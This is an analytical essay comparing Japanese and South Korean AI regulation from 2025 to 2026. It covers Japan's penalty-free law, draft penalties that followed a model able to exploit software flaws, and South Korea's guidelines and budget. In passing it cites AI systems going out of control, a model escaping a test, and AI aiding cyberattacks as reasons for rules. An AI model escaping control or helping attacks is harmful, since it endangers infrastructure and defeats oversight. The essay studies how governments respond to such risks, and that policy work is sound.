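Japan's AI Promotion Act has no fines, even though the Cabinet Office's background to the law says that many people are anxious about AI's risks, as well as that Japan is behind in developing and using AI. Parliament passed the law in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The government can investigate AI companies and give them guidance, but the companies have been free to ignore its questions, and some have.

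Greater use of AI was one of the law's aims, and officials may have seen anxiety as an obstacle to it, because people tend not to use products they distrust. On this view, a law that let the government investigate problems and advise companies could reassure the public without discouraging the industry. This would explain how fear and slow adoption could both be reasons for the same law.

Officials also learned little from the public's anxiety about what to do. People worried about many different harms, and officials could say that existing laws covered a lot of them. No scandal had led people to demand a specific measure, as they had demanded punishment for those who watched sexual deepfakes. Both houses of the Japanese parliament attached resolutions to the law, a common way for legislators to record their concerns without changing a bill.

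It is also possible that officials had already decided on a law to promote AI and added public anxiety as a second justification. Records showing when public anxiety first appeared in their drafts, and what they changed because of it, would help to settle this. In 2026 a new American model led the same government to conclude that the law was too weak, which suggests that the amount of anxiety had not determined how strict the law would be.

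### Japan's turn towards penalties

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and write working code to exploit them. On 12 May Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her cabinet to prepare cybersecurity measures as soon as possible (Jiji Press, *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*, 2026). Six days later the government had a package that included stronger defences for 15 kinds of infrastructure (Jiji Press, *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures*, 2026).

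On 14 July, before news of the attack on Hugging Face broke, Japan's cabinet revised its AI plan, which was only seven months old. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) says the new plan calls for a much stronger AI Safety Institute, but also for AI developed in Japan, to avoid relying too heavily on a few foreign suppliers. Asia Today's *'해킹하는 AI' 등장 日 비상* (2026), drawing on a Mainichi Shimbun report, says Mythos directly caused the revision and describes a growing view that the government could not leave the problem to companies.

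The government set up an expert panel on stricter rules in October. On 11 November the Cabinet Office's working group discussed a first draft that included safety duties for high-performance AI and orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The meeting was private, and Anthropic, OpenAI's Japanese arm and the telecoms company NTT gave their views. SBS News, citing the Mainichi, says the government wanted to be able to force uncooperative companies to act if high-performance AI went out of control or helped terrorists carry out cyberattacks. Loss of control therefore became an official reason for legislation in Japan within about four months of the Hugging Face attack.

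A government panel published a fuller outline on 27 November. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) describes duties for providers of services that are powerful enough to cause widespread harm and have enough users in Japan to pose a risk. These providers would have to block answers that help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to tell the government about serious harm or a specific danger of it. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, from Vietnam's national broadcaster, adds that companies would have to report incidents in which an AI system malfunctioned.

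If a company fell short, the government would first recommend a correction. If the company ignored the recommendation without good reason, the government would issue an order. Only defying that order or a request for information would lead to a penalty. The outline doesn't specify an amount, but the newspaper Nikkei has reported a maximum of 100 million yen (about $627,000). That is nearly 30 times the South Korean limit, though still trivial for OpenAI or Google. The panel has not decided whether officials should be able to inspect companies' premises. All other AI would stay under voluntary rules.

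The government wants to submit the bill to parliament in 2027, and ministries, companies or the governing parties could still weaken it. The ruling party's 2024 proposal did not become law, but this time a government panel wrote the outline, which includes penalties.

### South Korea's response and its budget

South Korea's government responded to the same events with guidelines, research and faster development of its own AI. In September 2026 its internet security agency, KISA, said it would revise its AI security guide to cover systems that act on their own. The guide advises companies and does not ban anything. Infobae's *Seúl revisará sus recomendaciones de ciberseguridad de IA* (2026) attributes the revision to the Hugging Face attack, but according to the German report *Nach OpenAI-Hack*, KISA told Reuters the revision was not a specific response to the attack.

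The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that South Korea was in no position to slow down, and spoke of taking responsibility for speed. His ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun's *안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026). The guidelines cover AI in sensitive fields such as hospitals and lending, so they might not apply to a general-purpose model that escaped from a test.

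On 1 October the presidential committee on AI strategy held a seminar on calls to slow AI development. 박 (2026) reports in *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* that the committee wanted to keep developing frontier models while strengthening checks and controls more quickly. Choi Dae-seon, who runs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said that neither the existing law's high-impact rules nor its computing threshold could deal fully with models whose abilities were becoming broader and less predictable. Kim Sung-hoon, head of the South Korean AI company Upstage, wanted the country to develop self-improving AI before considering a slowdown, according to iNews24's *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026).

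In November the committee set up a task force on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The task force has until June 2027 to choose ten additions to the national AI plan. This is a slow start, but it gives part of the government a reason to study superintelligence.

South Korea's AI budget suggests that the government gives little attention to AI's harms. Korea JoongAng Daily counted 533 government AI projects in 2026 and found that only two directly addressed harms. One runs a service for reporting problems such as false output and criminal misuse, and the other gathers evidence on the social effects of new technology. Together they cost 1.42 billion won, about 0.014% of the 9.9 trillion won AI budget.

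This count probably understates spending on safety. A science ministry official told the newspaper that there would be more such projects if work on safe and reliable AI were included. A project that tests whether models can help people build weapons might not mention "adverse effects" in its description. The newspaper's coverage also focused more on crime, weaker thinking and damaged relationships than on catastrophe. Each country's spending on its safety institute, and the number of people there who test frontier models, would better measure support for the Seoul promises. The ministry official gave no figure, and the reports on Japan's new AI plan don't say how much the country will spend on strengthening its institute.

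In June 2026 the South Korean institute agreed to work with OpenAI on ways of evaluating AI security, after similar partnerships in the United States, Britain and Japan, according to IANS's *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026). South Korean law also sets a computing threshold, and Japan is drafting penalties, so the promises now have some support in both countries. One part of them still has little backing, because neither the South Korean rules nor the Japanese outline, as described so far, names a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

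### Industry, ministries and Washington

South Korean leaders usually attribute their caution about regulation to competition with other countries. In August, Ha Jung-woo, who runs the strategy committee day to day, recalled that the United States had restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June. He warned that such controls could return and that unequal access to the best models could create gaps in national capabilities (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). A government that fears losing access to foreign AI has a strong reason to help its own developers. But Japan has the same fear and is still drafting penalties, so rivalry doesn't necessarily rule out regulation. Rivalry may also explain less of South Korea's caution than it seems to, because voters elected a president who promised to build the industry.

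A shortage of domestic frontier developers could also have delayed frontier-risk rules. As Kim Hyun argued, a country that has not reached the frontier has little to slow down. Legislators may also doubt that they can control a company in California, although a country can regulate any company that sells to its residents, and both governments have chosen to cover foreign providers. Having few domestic developers should also make regulation easier in one respect, since foreign companies would bear most of the cost and employ few local voters. But South Korea hopes to have frontier developers of its own soon, and rules written for OpenAI would then apply to them as well.

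Ministries also shape the law more than voters do. In South Korea the science ministry drafted the detailed rules, postponed the fines and runs the programmes that promote AI. By September 2025 it had committed to "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. More than half of the strategy committee's 13 legal functions concern promoting the industry, and the committee cannot compel ministries to follow its decisions. The influence of ministries fits the gap between the South Korean law and its enforcement very well, because the Assembly had already accepted penalties when the ministry postponed them. It does not explain whether officials will favour mild or strict rules, since Japanese officials produced both the mild law of 2025 and the stricter outline of 2026.

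Pressure from Washington may have slowed frontier-risk rules, but this is hard to document. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he says China would benefit. In November 2025, South Korea promised in a joint statement with the United States that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. That promise might make a ministry hesitate to fine OpenAI. However, the grace period also protects South Korean companies, and there is no public evidence that the United States asked for it. Japan, like South Korea, depends on the United States for its defence, and the likely targets of its bill are American companies. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

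Americans were far more nervous about AI products than the Japanese, and in September 2026 most of them wanted slower development, yet their president rejected it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the main public warnings and the Bletchley summit. When they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If even strong worry produces little pressure, weaker worry in Japan or South Korea can't by itself explain why frontier-risk rules did not pass quickly there. However, some US states did go further, since the Japanese outline refers to reporting deadlines in laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws could be evidence that public demand matters, although the legislators may have acted for other reasons.

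The comparison between Japan and South Korea best distinguishes these explanations. Both countries want to catch up in AI, rely on American models and leave much of policy to ministries. In 2026 they differed mainly in how their governments saw powerful AI. Japan's government treated Mythos as a threat to banks, power companies and telephone networks, while South Korean officials spoke more about what their country would lose if it could not build or buy such models. It is still unclear why the two governments reached different conclusions. South Korea already had a law that imposed some duties, so its officials may have felt less need for a new one.

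### Whether political silence keeps the issue obscure

Weak public demand for frontier-risk rules could be a result of government inaction as well as a cause. Reporters write a great deal about what ministers say and do. If no minister talks about losing control of AI, the subject stays in the foreign news pages, few people think it is their government's business, and politicians conclude that nobody cares. Polls would show weak demand in this case too, but voters would not be responsible for it.

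Some of what happened in South Korea fits this account. Officials discussed the slowdown in autumn 2026, but mainly to say it did not apply to their country. A voter who had seen the American news could easily conclude that there was nothing to ask of her own representative. Kim Hyun's interviewer said people wanted to know what the government and the Assembly were preparing, and Kim agreed that this was a natural question.

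But an issue can become prominent without politicians. Victims of sexual deepfakes, and the journalists and activists who took up their cause, made the problem impossible for the Assembly to ignore. In the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues examined, interest in "AI regulation" was close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. In both cases, people responded after individuals had been harmed. Loss of control has so far mostly harmed companies, so it might have remained obscure even if ministers had talked about it more.

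Researchers could test the effect of political silence in Japan, where Takaichi's instruction of 12 May made the danger of a foreign model a matter for her own government. They could count Japanese articles about dangerous AI in the weeks before and after the instruction, excluding those that only report it. If the remaining articles became more common, and more of them discussed Japanese policy, that would suggest that leaders can make the issue salient. The researchers would have to account for news about Mythos, which was spreading at the same time.

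### The three predictions

| If weak demand is the explanation | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Concern or salience should be lower than in places that acted | Undecided | Fail on concern, undecided on salience |
| Politicians should act on AI issues where demand is strong | Fail on deepfakes | Pass |
| Policy should change when demand changes | Fail, on limited evidence | Undecided |

Support for the 2023 extinction statement was higher in South Korea than in the three European Union countries in the same survey, so low concern can't explain why South Korea's government did less. The published summary doesn't give Japan's exact figure, so Japan can't be ranked against France or Italy. There is no good comparison of salience for either Japan or South Korea. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out the narrower claim, that the break comes at the second step, though AI's low ranking in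 Europe in 2025 weakens it.

South Korea fits the second prediction mainly because of its sexual deepfake law. Public anger came first, legislators responded within weeks, and nobody voted against the bill. The ban on election deepfakes adds little evidence, since legislators had their own reasons to want it. The sexual deepfake law is also better evidence of how legislators respond to crimes with identifiable victims than of how they respond to concerns about AI in general. South Koreans also worry a great deal about their jobs, but on that subject Kim Hyun mostly called for better data and more training.

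In Japan, strong demand did not produce a comparable law. In Yomiuri's 2024 survey, 89% of respondents wanted regulation of false information made with AI. A year later parliament passed an AI law without penalties, and no national deepfake ban like South Korea's seems to have followed, although victims can use older laws on defamation and obscenity. The government is now drafting its first AI penalties, but for cyberattacks and weapons rather than deepfakes. The cyber rules do not seem to be a response to public demand. In a November 2026 poll, three in four people wanted the government to do more about leaks of personal data, but Takaichi had ordered action six months earlier, and reports on her decision mention concern about what Mythos could do to computer systems, not pressure from voters.

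The third prediction fails in Japan because policy changed direction twice without a matching change in opinion. Officials moved away from binding rules between early 2024 and early 2025. No annual poll on catastrophic risk covers those months, but nervousness about AI in general was higher in 2026 than in 2023, so a sudden loss of interest in between is unlikely. Worry was growing when officials turned back towards regulation in 2026, but a new model from Anthropic better explains the timing.

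Nobody has repeated the 2023 question about extinction in South Korea, so it is unclear whether public demand has changed. The science ministry has to decide whether to extend the grace period after January 2027. A poll before then that repeated the question, and also asked whether frontier AI companies should face fines, would show whether the ministry's decision followed public opinion or went against it.
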